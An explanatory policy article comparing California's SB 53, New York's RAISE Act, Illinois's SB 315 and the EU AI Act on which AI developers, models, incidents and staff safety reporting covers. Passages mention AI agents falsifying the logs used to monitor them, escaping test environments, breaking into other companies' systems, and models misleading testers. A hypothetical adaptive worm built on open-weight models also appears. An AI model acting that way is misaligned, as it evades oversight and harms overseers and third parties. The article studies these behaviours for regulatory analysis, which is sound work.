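# Which AI models, staff and contractors mandatory safety reporting covers

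## What the reporting laws require and how scope limits them

Mandatory safety reporting laws for artificial intelligence (AI) require the companies that build the most capable AI models to publish documents about how they handle severe risks, file confidential summaries with a government office, and notify that office when certain serious incidents occur. California, New York and Illinois have enacted such laws, and the European Union has comparable rules in its AI Act. All of them apply to a narrow set of developers, models and events, and officials generally learn about anything else only if someone volunteers it.

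California legislated first. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill from the 2024 session and then convened a group of experts, who published their final report in June 2025, according to *SB 53* (2025), the bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Newsom approved the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), formally named the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act but usually called SB 53, on September 29, 2025.

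*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the reasoning behind SB 53. Lawmakers may lock in rules that do not work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 tries to avoid this dilemma by producing evidence. Companies design their own precautions and disclose the grounds for them, and public bodies check the claims. The law's definitions therefore matter more than usual, because they determine what evidence it produces.

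The three states' laws define most of their terms in nearly the same words. A frontier model is a broadly trained, general-purpose model that used more than 10^26 computing operations in training. A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained, or begun to train, such a model. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. The laws address catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident of a listed kind. The listed kinds include expert-level help with a biological weapon and a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

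### Five channels out of the company

The other two states based their laws on SB 53, so its text is the easiest place to see how safety information reaches people outside a developer.

California law requires a large frontier developer to publish a frontier AI framework on its website, describing how it identifies, measures and reduces catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the capability thresholds that the company watches for, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model) and the risks of using its own models internally. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. It may redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of material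 it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. A large developer that breaks its own framework can be fined, though the law sets no standard that the precautions themselves must meet.

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. A smaller frontier developer's report need only give a website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and the restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and state how far outside evaluators took part. A company may put all this in its system card, the technical document that developers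 already tend to publish with a new model.

Companies also use models that they have not released, and often use released ones in ways that outsiders cannot observe. A large frontier developer must send summaries of its assessments of the risks from this internal use to the California Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies. The public does not see these summaries, which are exempt from the state's Public Records Act, and within the agency only staff with a specific need may read them. An earlier version of the bill would have made such assessments public, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, but legislators changed this late in the process, along with several other provisions that opponents disliked.

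Every frontier developer, large or small, must report a critical safety incident to the same agency within 15 days of discovering it. That term covers four kinds of event, most of which involve harm that has already happened. The report gives the date, why the event qualifies, a short plain description and whether internal use played a part. If the developer finds an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also file reports, but the agency is required to review only developers' reports. Officials can pass a report on to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, while the public gets an anonymized annual total.

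The remaining channel is disclosure by individual employees. SB 53 protects covered employees, roughly those whose jobs include managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They are protected if they have reasonable cause to believe that what they disclose shows a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the Act. They may report to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the power to investigate. Developers may not retaliate or write contracts that prevent these disclosures. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. Covered employees' reports are exempt from public-records requests, and the state again publishes only an anonymized annual account.

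The public can read two of the five, the framework and the transparency report, and the company writes both. A state office might learn something from the other three that the company would rather not publicize, but the law keeps those confidential. The Legislature's stated reason is that such documents may contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That concern is reasonable for a report on a security hole that is still open, but weaker for an old incident whose causes the developer fixed long ago. The exemption has no expiry date, even for old incidents.

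### The regimes in December 2026

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of New York's law on December 19, 2025, and the final amendment on March 27, 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on January 1, 2027. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, called Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), will administer it. The Paypers (2026), a trade publication, reported that the state had opened a portal where large developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, must register by the effective date.

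The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, became law in July 2026 and takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and undergo an annual independent third-party audit start a year later. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) also gives 2028 as the start date for incident reports, transparency reports and staff protection. The Act attaches that date only to the framework and the audit, so the better reading is that the other duties begin when the Act takes effect. On that reading, a large developer must summarize the risk assessments its framework calls for during 2027, before Illinois requires it to have a framework, though in practice California already does.

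| Regime | In force | Deadline for incident reports | Who receives them | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | Office of Emergency Services; in 24-hour cases, a suitable authority such as the police | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | 72 hours from a determination or a reasonable belief; 24 hours as in California | DIGIT; in 24-hour cases, as in California | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
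| Illinois, SB 315 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit from January 1, 2028 | 72 hours from a reasonable belief; 24 hours as in California | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the Attorney General; in 24-hour cases, as in California | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | Duties on general-purpose models since August 2, 2025; fines since August 2, 2026 | "Without undue delay" under the Act; 2 to 15 days under the Code, by type of harm | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

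California's 15-day deadline runs from the discovery of the incident. The 72-hour deadline in New York and Illinois starts once the developer has learned enough to reasonably believe one has occurred, which makes it harder to delay reporting until an internal investigation ends. The schedules for internal-use summaries also differ. California lets the developer choose a different schedule, while the other two states require the regulator's agreement. The National Law Review (2026) reports that New York's current guidance sets the deadline at 30 days after each calendar quarter.

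New York's Act has no section on disclosures by staff, so people at a developer there must rely on other law. Illinois copied California's protections and added its emergency agency to the list of recipients. Illinois also requires an audit, which has no equivalent in the other two states, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The audit amounts to a sixth channel because the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving the report.

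Illinois and New York keep roughly the same things confidential as California does, but each law cites the wrong section in one of its exemptions. Illinois exempts staff reports "made under Section 30" from its Freedom of Information Act, but the staff protections are in Section 20. New York's exemption for internal-use assessments cites section 1421, but the duty to file them is in section 1422. A court would probably read both exemptions as the drafters meant them.

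The EU's AI Act places its heavier duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". It presumes such risk from 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, so the state laws reach fewer models, as Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026) also notes. Article 55 of the Act requires these providers to assess and reduce systemic risks and to report serious incidents. Most of the detail is in the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which providers can voluntarily sign to show compliance. Its reporting deadlines are two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Signatories send their safety framework and a report on each model to the AI Office, but publish summaries only where that helps to assess or reduce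 systemic risk. European officials may therefore see more than their American counterparts, while the European public has a weaker claim to see anything.

Fines in the three states apply only to large frontier developers. Smaller ones are also legally required to report incidents, but SB 53 sets no civil penalty if they fail to. The fines are modest even for large developers. California's maximum for a single violation is $1 million, or 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million.

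No federal law in the United States broadly requires AI developers to disclose dangerous model behavior that has not yet caused concrete harm, the news outlet CNA reported in an explainer of September 16, 2026. Other federal and state rules cover some cases. A publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of judging it material to investors, and every state has a law on notifying people whose personal data has leaked. A developer that finds alarming behavior in testing may not have to disclose it under any of these rules if there has been no leak, no consumer has been injured and investors are unaffected. Members of Congress have introduced bills to change that. According to Latham & Watkins, President Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up a government review of new frontier models, but companies take part voluntarily.

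### Four tests, and what counts as complete

Safety information is sure to reach the official record only if the law covers the developer, the model and the event, and the person who knows about it can report safely. The first three are legal conditions of the developer's duty to report an incident. The fourth is practical, and it matters because companies learn of incidents through people. California's 15-day reporting period starts only when the developer discovers the incident, and a developer that says nothing about an incident it has discovered may face no questions unless someone inside the company speaks up.

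Suppose that, during ordinary work, an AI agent falsifies the logs its developer uses to monitor it, in a way that clearly raises the risk of a catastrophe. If the developer trained the agent's model above the threshold, it must report the event. Changing these facts one at a time shows how each test can fail.

- The company running the agent is a shipping firm that licenses the model and has trained nothing. It is not a frontier developer, so it owes no report. The model's maker would owe one, but only if it found out.
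- The agent runs on a smaller model that the developer trained below the threshold. California encourages a report in this case and does not require it.
- The agent leaves the logs alone and breaks into a supplier's computers, causing $2 million in losses and no injuries. Nobody has died or suffered bodily harm, the damage is far below $1 billion, and the agent has not deceived its developer. On the natural reading this is not a critical safety incident.
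- The event is the original one, but the only person who notices is a contractor who fears losing the contract. SB 53's protection for covered employees does not extend to contractors. The contractor stays silent, the developer never discovers the event, and the clock never starts.

From the state's side the four outcomes look identical, because in each of them no report arrives.

Completeness is the share of relevant events, models or people that a reporting system captures. Measuring it requires first deciding which ones are relevant. If every developer obeys SB 53, reporting is complete for the events the law defines, but it could still miss most cases in which a model escaped its controls.

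The share falls when the law doesn't require a report (a scope gap) or when a developer doesn't make a report the law requires (non-compliance). If 20 events like the one above happened in a year, the definitions covered five of them, and developers reported four, compliance would be 80 percent and completeness would be 20 percent. Only one of the 16 missing reports would violate the law, and fines and investigations could recover it. The other 15 events would stay out of the record unless legislators changed the definitions or companies chose to disclose them.

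The developer first judges whether an event qualifies for reporting. The National Law Review advises companies to compare the facts with the definition and document the conclusion. A company that does this honestly and decides not to report may have found a real gap in the law's scope, or may have misread the law. An outsider cannot tell which without seeing the company's documentation.

California's gaps are mostly deliberate. Late amendments changed all four tests, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Legislators raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, excluded models below the computing threshold, narrowed some incident categories to cases that result in harm, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. They acknowledge in the bill's findings that smaller companies,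 or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that further legislation may then be needed.

Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. Those definitions bear on the first two tests. The Act schedules no such review for the definitions of critical safety incident and covered employee.

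## Which developers and models are covered

A developer's duties under the three state laws depend mostly on how many computing operations it used to train its model and how much revenue it and its affiliates had in the previous year. The number of operations determines whether the developer has any duties, and the revenue determines whether it has the heavier ones.

### The compute and revenue tests

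California's threshold of 10^26 operations covers the total computing used for the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training on narrower material), reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts at a task) or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. Otherwise, a developer could stay under the threshold by ending the original run early and doing the rest of the training afterwards.

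The model must also be general-purpose, however much computing power it took. One that only predicts how proteins fold would fall outside the law, even if it were useful to someone designing a toxin.

A company can be a frontier developer without releasing the model or even finishing its training, as long as it has used or intends to use that much computing power. For the revenue test, a company's affiliates are anyone who controls it, anyone it controls, and anyone under the same control. The test uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, so a startup whose annual revenue first passes $500 million in 2027 does not become a large frontier developer until January 2028.

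In California, developers that cross the compute line have four duties: they must publish the short transparency report, report incidents, make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and protect covered employees. The other duties and the fines apply only to developers that are also above the revenue line, so most of SB 53's requirements depend on both thresholds, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out in October 2025. Outside analysts estimated at the time that only a few models exceeded the compute line. New York also requires registration and has a separate penalty of $1,000 a day for specified filing failures, according to the National Law Review.

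Coverage also depends on the individual model. A large frontier developer that sells a small model alongside its flagship does not have to produce a transparency report for the small one if training it took fewer than 10^26 operations. New York's Act applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operating wholly or partly in the state, wherever the company has its headquarters. It exempts qualifying research at accredited New York colleges and universities.

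### Six invented cases

The companies and figures in this table are invented.

| Case | Above 10^26 (US states)? | Above 10^25 (EU)? | Developer's status in the US states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late crosser: original run of 7 × 10^25, then reinforcement learning of 4 × 10^25 | Yes, 1.1 × 10^26 in total | Yes | Frontier developer |
| Middle-sized model: one run of 5 × 10^25 | No | Yes | None |
| Imitator: 3 × 10^24, trained on the outputs of a model that took 2 × 10^26 | Probably not | No | None |
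| Rich laboratory: 3 × 10^26, $3 billion from investors, $20 million in revenue | Yes | Yes | Frontier developer, not large |
| Subsidiary: 3 × 10^26, no revenue, parent company with $2 billion in revenue | Yes | Yes | Large frontier developer |
| Adapter: adds 10^24 to another company's model, which took 2 × 10^26 | Yes, for the model | Yes, for the model | Probably none |

If a developer crosses the threshold late, its duties can begin after its model is already on sale. Suppose it releases the model after the original training run, then crosses the threshold by adding reinforcement learning six months later. The updated version needs a transparency report, even though the original version did not.

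The imitator is harder to classify. Its engineers used distillation, in which a large model answers many questions and a smaller one learns to reproduce the answers. The smaller model can gain much of the larger one's ability at a fraction of the cost. SB 53 counts the computing for a model's own training and for changes to a preceding model. A model trained from scratch is not a modified version of the one it imitates, so the larger model's 2 × 10^26 operations probably don't count toward the smaller model's total. The Act has no explicit rule for the computing used to generate the answers.

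The version of New York's law that Governor Hochul signed in December 2025 counted distilled models as frontier models if they cost more than $5 million in computing, according to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety And Education Act* (2026). But the law's duties applied only to large developers, which then meant companies that had spent over $100 million on computing, so a startup that distilled someone else's model for $8 million would have had no duties. The final version dropped the clause on distilled models, and its test, as the National Law Review sets it out, counts only the original training and the developer's later modifications.

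The rich laboratory would have to report a critical safety incident to California within 15 days, but the state could not fine it for failing to report. The state would also receive no framework or internal-use summary from it. If a corporation with $2 billion in revenue bought control of the laboratory, the laboratory would have the same duties as the subsidiary in the table, even if its staff and model stayed the same.

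### The European tests

The developer of the middle-sized model has duties under the EU's AI Act but none under the state laws. The European threshold is also more flexible. In a passage quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the working group that Governor Newsom convened after his 2024 veto explains that the 10^25 figure is a default and that Annex XIII of the AI Act lets the regulator consider other evidence: the number of parameters, the size of the data set, the cost, time and energy of training, results on capability tests, and the model's reach, such as whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can also alert the regulator to a model that meets no numerical threshold. SB 53 gives California's officials no such power over a model below its threshold.

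In the EU, a firm that modifies someone else's model can become a provider, the AI Act's term for the company responsible for a model. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, this happens if the firm's own training used more than a third of the computing power that went into the original model. If the original took 3 × 10^25 operations, the firm would need to add more than 10^25. Ordinary fine-tuning takes far less, and building software around a model involves no training, so few firms that adapt a model will become providers this way.

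SB 53 has a similar effect because its definition of a frontier developer requires the person training the model to have used, or intend to use, the threshold amount of computing on it. The adapter in the table contributed one percent of that amount, so on the natural reading it is not a frontier developer, even though the model it sells took more than 10^26 operations in total. The National Law Review is more cautious about New York's Act and advises companies that fine-tune or materially modify models to examine closely whether the Act covers them.

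### An agent on an open-weight model

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download these open-weight models, run them privately and change them. Others use these models to build agents, which are software that lets a model take actions such as browsing the web or controlling a computer.

In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads from device to device. Matias and Zhang (2026) cite the demonstration in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, which summarizes their policy memo for the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University. They consider the demonstration more worrying than the escapes from test environments that frontier developers disclosed that summer.

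The Toronto researchers built on existing models, so they are not frontier developers. Models small enough to run on local machines very likely took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, in which case their makers don't have to report anything either. If one of the models were above that threshold, its maker would have to report only what it discovered, and a company that has given away its model's weights has few ways to find out how others use them. A controlled demonstration that harms nobody would not be a critical safety incident anyway. But if a commercial firm built the same agent, released it and lost control of it, the firm would still not be a frontier developer, and the model would still very likely be below the threshold.

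New York Governor Hochul anticipated part of this problem. In her memo on signing the first version of the RAISE Act, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), she wrote that when a developer reports an incident with a model modified by an unaffiliated third party, it may describe the limits of its own knowledge. That is fair to the developer, but it leaves the state with an incomplete report, and the firm that knows the missing facts has no duty to supply them.

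### How California narrowed the definitions

The late amendments to SB 53 were made on September 5, 2025, six days before the Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection heard the bill. They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, so a developer with revenue of $300 million no longer had to write a safety framework. The bill also no longer covered models below the compute threshold.

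The amendments also made those two decisions harder for the state to revisit. Under the previous text, the Attorney General could adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. The amendments replaced that power with the Department of Technology's annual recommendations, which have no effect unless the Legislature passes a bill. The predecessor bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024 would have gone further by creating a Board of Frontier Models with authority to update the scope by regulation.

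The Act, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), directs the department to favor definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. The department must also consult academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies, and consider the thresholds in federal law and international standards. The stated aim is to make "frontier model" apply to models at the frontier of AI development. That wording could hamper the review, because a cheap model two years behind the leaders might be able to help someone build a weapon without being at the frontier.

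The committee's analysis supports a broader reading. The committee expects that models capable of catastrophic harm may need less computing as training becomes more efficient, and it concludes that the department may recommend criteria based on what models can do. For large developers, the Act aims to cover those that are "well-resourced", which leaves room for a test based on investment or spending. In the Carnegie Endowment paper *Trust but Verify*, Scott Singer and colleagues count the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risk for years.

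### The case for using compute and revenue

The Legislature wrote in its findings that the thresholds are meant to track the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies whose systems are less advanced.

1. A model can contribute to a catastrophe only if it has unusual general ability, such as expert knowledge of biology or skill at breaking into computers unaided.
2. This ability comes mostly from scale, so the models with the most training compute acquire it before others do.
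3. Few companies can afford to train such models, and those with high revenue can also afford to comply.
4. The company that trained a model knows the most about it and is best placed to notice when it goes wrong.

If all four are true, a few companies hold nearly all the safety information worth collecting, and the law can exempt everyone else.

Matias and Zhang argue that better criteria for risk than ability would include how autonomously a system acts, where it is deployed and which tools it can use. A mediocre model with unsupervised control of a hospital's computers could plausibly do more damage than a highly capable one that only answers questions. They note that people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026. Half of the downloaded agents were meant for unconstrained environments, and most of those could take actions such as browsing the web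 or controlling a computer. These figures measure how widely people have handed control to agents, but they are not evidence that any of those agents could kill 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, the level of harm the state laws address.

The premise about scale weakens over time. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, which is broadly favorable to SB 53, warns that algorithmic efficiency often doubles every 16 months and that a fixed threshold will miss new models that are equally powerful but take less compute. The department's first recommendations are due about 15 months after Newsom approved SB 53. At the foundation's rate, a developer could by then use a little over 5 × 10^25 operations to match a 2025 model trained with exactly the threshold amount of compute, and would not have to report.

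R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is one of the committee's own examples of a modern frontier model, but it was already far below the compute threshold before the law existed. DeepSeek's published figures for the underlying model imply roughly 3 × 10^24 operations, about 3 percent of the threshold. In his 2024 veto message, Newsom argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could create a false sense of security because smaller, specialized ones might prove as dangerous or more so. He later approved SB 53, which has the same compute threshold as the bill he vetoed. He had also objected to imposing stringent standards on basic uses of large models, and SB 53 mostly requires disclosure, which helps reconcile the two decisions. But his concern about a false sense of security applies to a disclosure law as well.

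A threshold based on compute can continue to cover the most capable models as efficiency improves, because leading developers can use the same improvements and still spend more on computing than anyone else. But it can miss the models that follow. The best defense of the present rule may be that reports about the leading models warn officials what cheaper models will be able to do a year or two later. This defense is weaker for incidents, because a cheaper model may have fewer safeguards than the leading model had, and users may have removed them from an open-weight model.

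Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), by contrast, warns that more developers may cross the threshold as computing becomes cheaper and investment continues, including some that lawmakers never meant to cover. A fixed threshold could both include an ordinary company with an inefficient model and exclude a more dangerous model whose developer used computing power efficiently.

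The premise about money is mistaken because a laboratory can have large resources without large revenue. Investors can pay for a training run years before the laboratory sells anything, as with the rich laboratory in the table. The affiliate rule solves this when the money comes from a parent company with large revenue, but a minority investor without control is not an affiliate.

The events of 2026 are mixed evidence for the last premise. Ben Snyder of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety legislation, said in StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) that every major frontier company had incidents in which its models took actions they were not supposed to take. If so, the thresholds did identify companies whose models misbehave in serious ways. But Matias and Zhang recount that companies with full access to their own systems missed several of these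 incidents, and found them only after OpenAI's agents broke into another AI company's systems in the summer and other developers went looking. The makers of open-weight models have much less information, and few people are searching for similar failures in the agents that other firms build. The concentration of known incidents at frontier developers may therefore partly reflect where people have looked.

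### Certainty and the burden on small firms

Defenders of the thresholds can answer that a company needs to know whether a law applies to it. Before training begins, a developer knows roughly how much computing power it plans to use, but it cannot know which tools a customer will later connect to the model. Outsiders have more trouble checking whether a developer meets the thresholds, because they usually have to estimate the computing power it used and many private companies do not publish their revenue.

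This answer is convincing against making a model developer's duties depend on how other people use its model. It has little force against giving the deploying firm a duty of its own, because that firm knows exactly how much autonomy and which tools it has given the agent. Matias and Zhang propose something close to this when they call for incident reporting across the whole supply chain. (Their description of the RAISE Act, with its audits and a monetary test for models, fits an earlier version of the bill, but their objection to compute thresholds applies equally to the final one.)

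The burden on small firms depends on what the law requires. A safety framework covering ten subjects takes specialist staff, and an audit costs money every year. California's incident report has only four short items, and a small company could write one in an afternoon once it understood what had happened. Deciding whether an event qualifies might take longer, and Matias and Zhang concede that there are no standards for AI incidents yet. They want the state to help develop them and to make reporting cheaper.

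The state would have to do much of the extra work created by wider reporting. If California's Office of Emergency Services had to review reports from everyone who runs an agent, as it must for frontier developers, it could receive far more reports than its staff could read, most of them trivial. A duty limited to agents that act without supervision in sensitive settings would be easier to manage, though lawmakers would have to define those settings.

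### Triggers based on capability

A law with a capability trigger would cover any model that can do certain dangerous things, such as guide a novice through making a pathogen or carry out a cyberattack unaided. Because the trigger depends on the danger itself, it would cover an efficient or distilled model that a compute threshold misses. Newsom's working group did not prescribe a capability trigger, but it concluded that no single metric would suffice and that governments should be able to change both the metrics and their threshold values.

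A capability trigger depends on knowing what a model can do, which is difficult to find out. A developer learns this only after paying for training, and a company that would rather not be covered has a reason not to test very hard. Matias and Zhang argue that reinforcement learning gives models an incentive to mislead testers and incident investigators, and that researchers have no reliable way to minimize the problem. If they are right, a capability trigger could miss the models that are best at hiding what they can do.

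The EU avoids some of this by combining a numerical default with official discretion. Large developers know in advance that the law covers them, and the regulator can add a smaller model when evidence about it emerges. For California, this looks better than replacing compute entirely with capability tests, but an agency would need the power to designate individual models and staff who can test them independently. That power would go further than the Attorney General's power that legislators removed in 2025.

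Newsom's advisers have since proposed rules that could apply much more widely. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reported on November 18 that they want the state to set baseline standards for all AI companies, require independent testing throughout training and deployment, and expand incident reporting. If the Legislature took "all AI companies" literally, the compute threshold would matter much less. The Legislature would still have to decide whether a shipping firm that runs an agent on someone else's model is an AI company.

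### RAISE Act 2.0

State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced a New York bill known as RAISE Act 2.0 at the end of October 2026. According to StateScoop, it would cover companies that have spent more than $1 billion developing frontier models over three years, partly to reach well-funded companies that have not yet released a public product. The rich laboratory in the table would qualify despite its small revenue. If it spent $400 million a year, it would pass the threshold after two and a half years.

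The first version of New York's RAISE Act also used a spending test, which identified large developers by what they had spent on computing, but the 2026 amendment replaced it with a revenue test, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. The new spending threshold is ten times the old one, although the two spending tests count different costs. Spending is a better guide than revenue to whether a company can train a dangerous model, because it measures what the company has put into its models. However, a spending test can also delay coverage. A new laboratory could spend $900 million on a single model in its first year and remain below the threshold.

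Covered developers would have to report every quarter on how much of their AI research they have automated. They would also have to report within 72 hours any significant increase in a model's risk or in its ability to automate research. State-licensed examiners would evaluate their safety practices. DIGIT, the office that administers the present Act, could limit the computing power they use for training and automated research when necessary to reduce catastrophic risk, and the Attorney General could ask a court to halt dangerous activities. PYMNTS, a business news outlet, reported that fines would reach $1 million a day for a first violation and $3 million a day for later ones.

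According to StateScoop, the spending test applies only to companies that already develop frontier models, so it would not cover the imitator, the adapter or an agent running on a small open-weight model. PYMNTS describes the bill as covering any developer that has spent over $1 billion on its models in three years. That version could also cover a company that trains many middle-sized models, each below 10^26 operations.

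## Models that have not been released

A model can be a frontier model under the state laws even if nobody outside the company ever uses it. But developers have to publish a transparency report about a model only if they deploy it, so they can use a model internally for years without publishing one.

### What counts as deploying

Giving a third party access to a model normally counts as deploying it. The California Legislature's Act makes an exception for access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model, and the New York State Senate (2026) used the same wording when it amended its own Act.

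It is sometimes easy to tell whether a developer has deployed a model. Giving it to a testing firm to look for dangerous abilities is not deployment, because the firm is evaluating the model rather than using it. But if a bank builds the model into its customer service, the developer has deployed it, even if the bank is the only customer and the contract is secret.

A preview program is harder to classify. Suppose a developer gives 20 software companies a new model for two months and asks for comments. The companies are testing the model, but they are also using it to write code that they will sell. The classification depends on the primary purpose of the access, and the Act does not specify whether the developer's purpose or the recipient's matters. The developer initially decides how to classify the program, but it would have trouble defending a long preview with paying customers as evaluation.

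The Act does not define "third party" either. An affiliate's revenue counts toward the $500 million threshold, but it is unclear whether an affiliate with access to the model is a third party. If it isn't, a laboratory could let 50,000 employees of its parent company use a model every day without publishing a transparency report.

A developer can also publish a model's work without deploying the model. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company announced around May 2026 that an internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry. Mathematicians could read the result but had no right to a report on the model that produced it.

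New York nearly adopted a wider trigger. The first version of its law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), counted using a frontier model as deploying it, unless the use was for training or developing that model, evaluating it or other frontier models, or complying with the law. A company whose staff used an unreleased model to run its servers would therefore have deployed it. On a close reading, so would a company that used one model to build the next, because the development exception covered only work on the model being used.

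Before deploying a model, a large developer would have had to publish a safety protocol, put safeguards in place and record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. It could not have deployed the model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The 2026 amendment replaced this definition with California's.

### What covers internal use instead

For unreleased models, the states rely mainly on the published framework and the confidential internal-use summary, and only large frontier developers must produce either one. If the rich laboratory in the earlier table kept its model in-house, California would learn about it only if a critical safety incident occurred or someone came forward.

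The framework's section on internal use must address the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must also explain how it reviews its risk assessments before deciding to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". A large developer that promises in its framework to test every model before staff use it, and then skips the tests, can be fined for breaking that framework. But a framework describes methods and need not name any model. No public record shows when staff began to use a model, so outsiders would rarely be able to spot the breach.

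Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that neither state defines "extensively". At one company, 30 researchers might each run hundreds of agents around the clock, while at another, 5,000 employees ask a model a few questions a day. The researchers' use is more extensive if measured by actions, but the employees' use is more extensive if measured by users. The researchers' agents are probably the greater risk, but each company decides which measure to use.

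California's Act specifies what the transparency report must contain but sets no such requirements for the internal-use summary. The summary need not name the models in use, give the number of people or agents using them, or list the safeguards the company has switched off for its staff. Kwon and Casper add that the state does not receive the underlying test data and cannot independently verify what a company sends.

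The September 2025 amendments moved these assessments from public disclosure to confidential filing and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. With only one of these changes, the public or an auditor could still have questioned a company's account of its internal models. Now only a few officials with a specific need to know can do so, and they see only a summary.

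Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, reads the transparency report as covering internal use too. This reading has some basis, because a large developer must summarize in that report the catastrophic-risk assessments it made under its framework, and the framework covers internal use. The committee's account of the amendments supports the opposite reading. On either reading, the developer publishes nothing until it deploys the model.

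### A developer that assesses nothing

SB 53 requires a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. Taken alone, that wording lets a developer avoid the summary by not doing an assessment. Gluck notes that neither California nor New York expressly requires specific tests, so it is unclear how much testing a company must do to comply.

A large developer that does not assess the risks of internal use would owe no summary, but it would probably still be violating SB 53. The Act requires it to write, implement and comply with a framework that describes how it approaches assessing and managing those risks. Publishing a framework that says the developer makes no such assessments would hardly satisfy that requirement, particularly as courts must construe the Act liberally. If the framework did describe adequate assessments, the developer would probably be violating the Act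 by not carrying them out.

A developer that assesses very little is in a safer position. It could commit in its framework to one assessment a year, covering only models that more than half its staff use, and keep that commitment. It would then have to send only one summary a year, about models it had selected. The Act doesn't require a notice in quarters when there is nothing to send, so the Office of Emergency Services cannot tell whether a company made no assessment or made one and withheld it. Requiring a short statement in each quarter without an assessment, with the reason, would remove that doubt and would take developers almost no effort.

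The present wording also gives companies a mild reason not to look for problems. Every additional assessment creates another document for the state, and a developer that suspects a problem with an internal model can keep it out of the filings for longer by delaying the formal assessment.

### New York's quarterly filings

New York copied the phrase "any assessment", so it has the same problem, but its regulator has more powers, including a veto over other filing schedules. If the first quarter covered is January to March 2027, the first summaries would be due by April 30 under the 30-day deadline that the National Law Review describes.

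New York's registration duty also applies to companies that release nothing. A large frontier developer needs a current disclosure statement on file to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement mostly covers ownership, addresses and contacts. Kwon and Casper note that officials learn from registration who the developers are, but not which systems they run internally.

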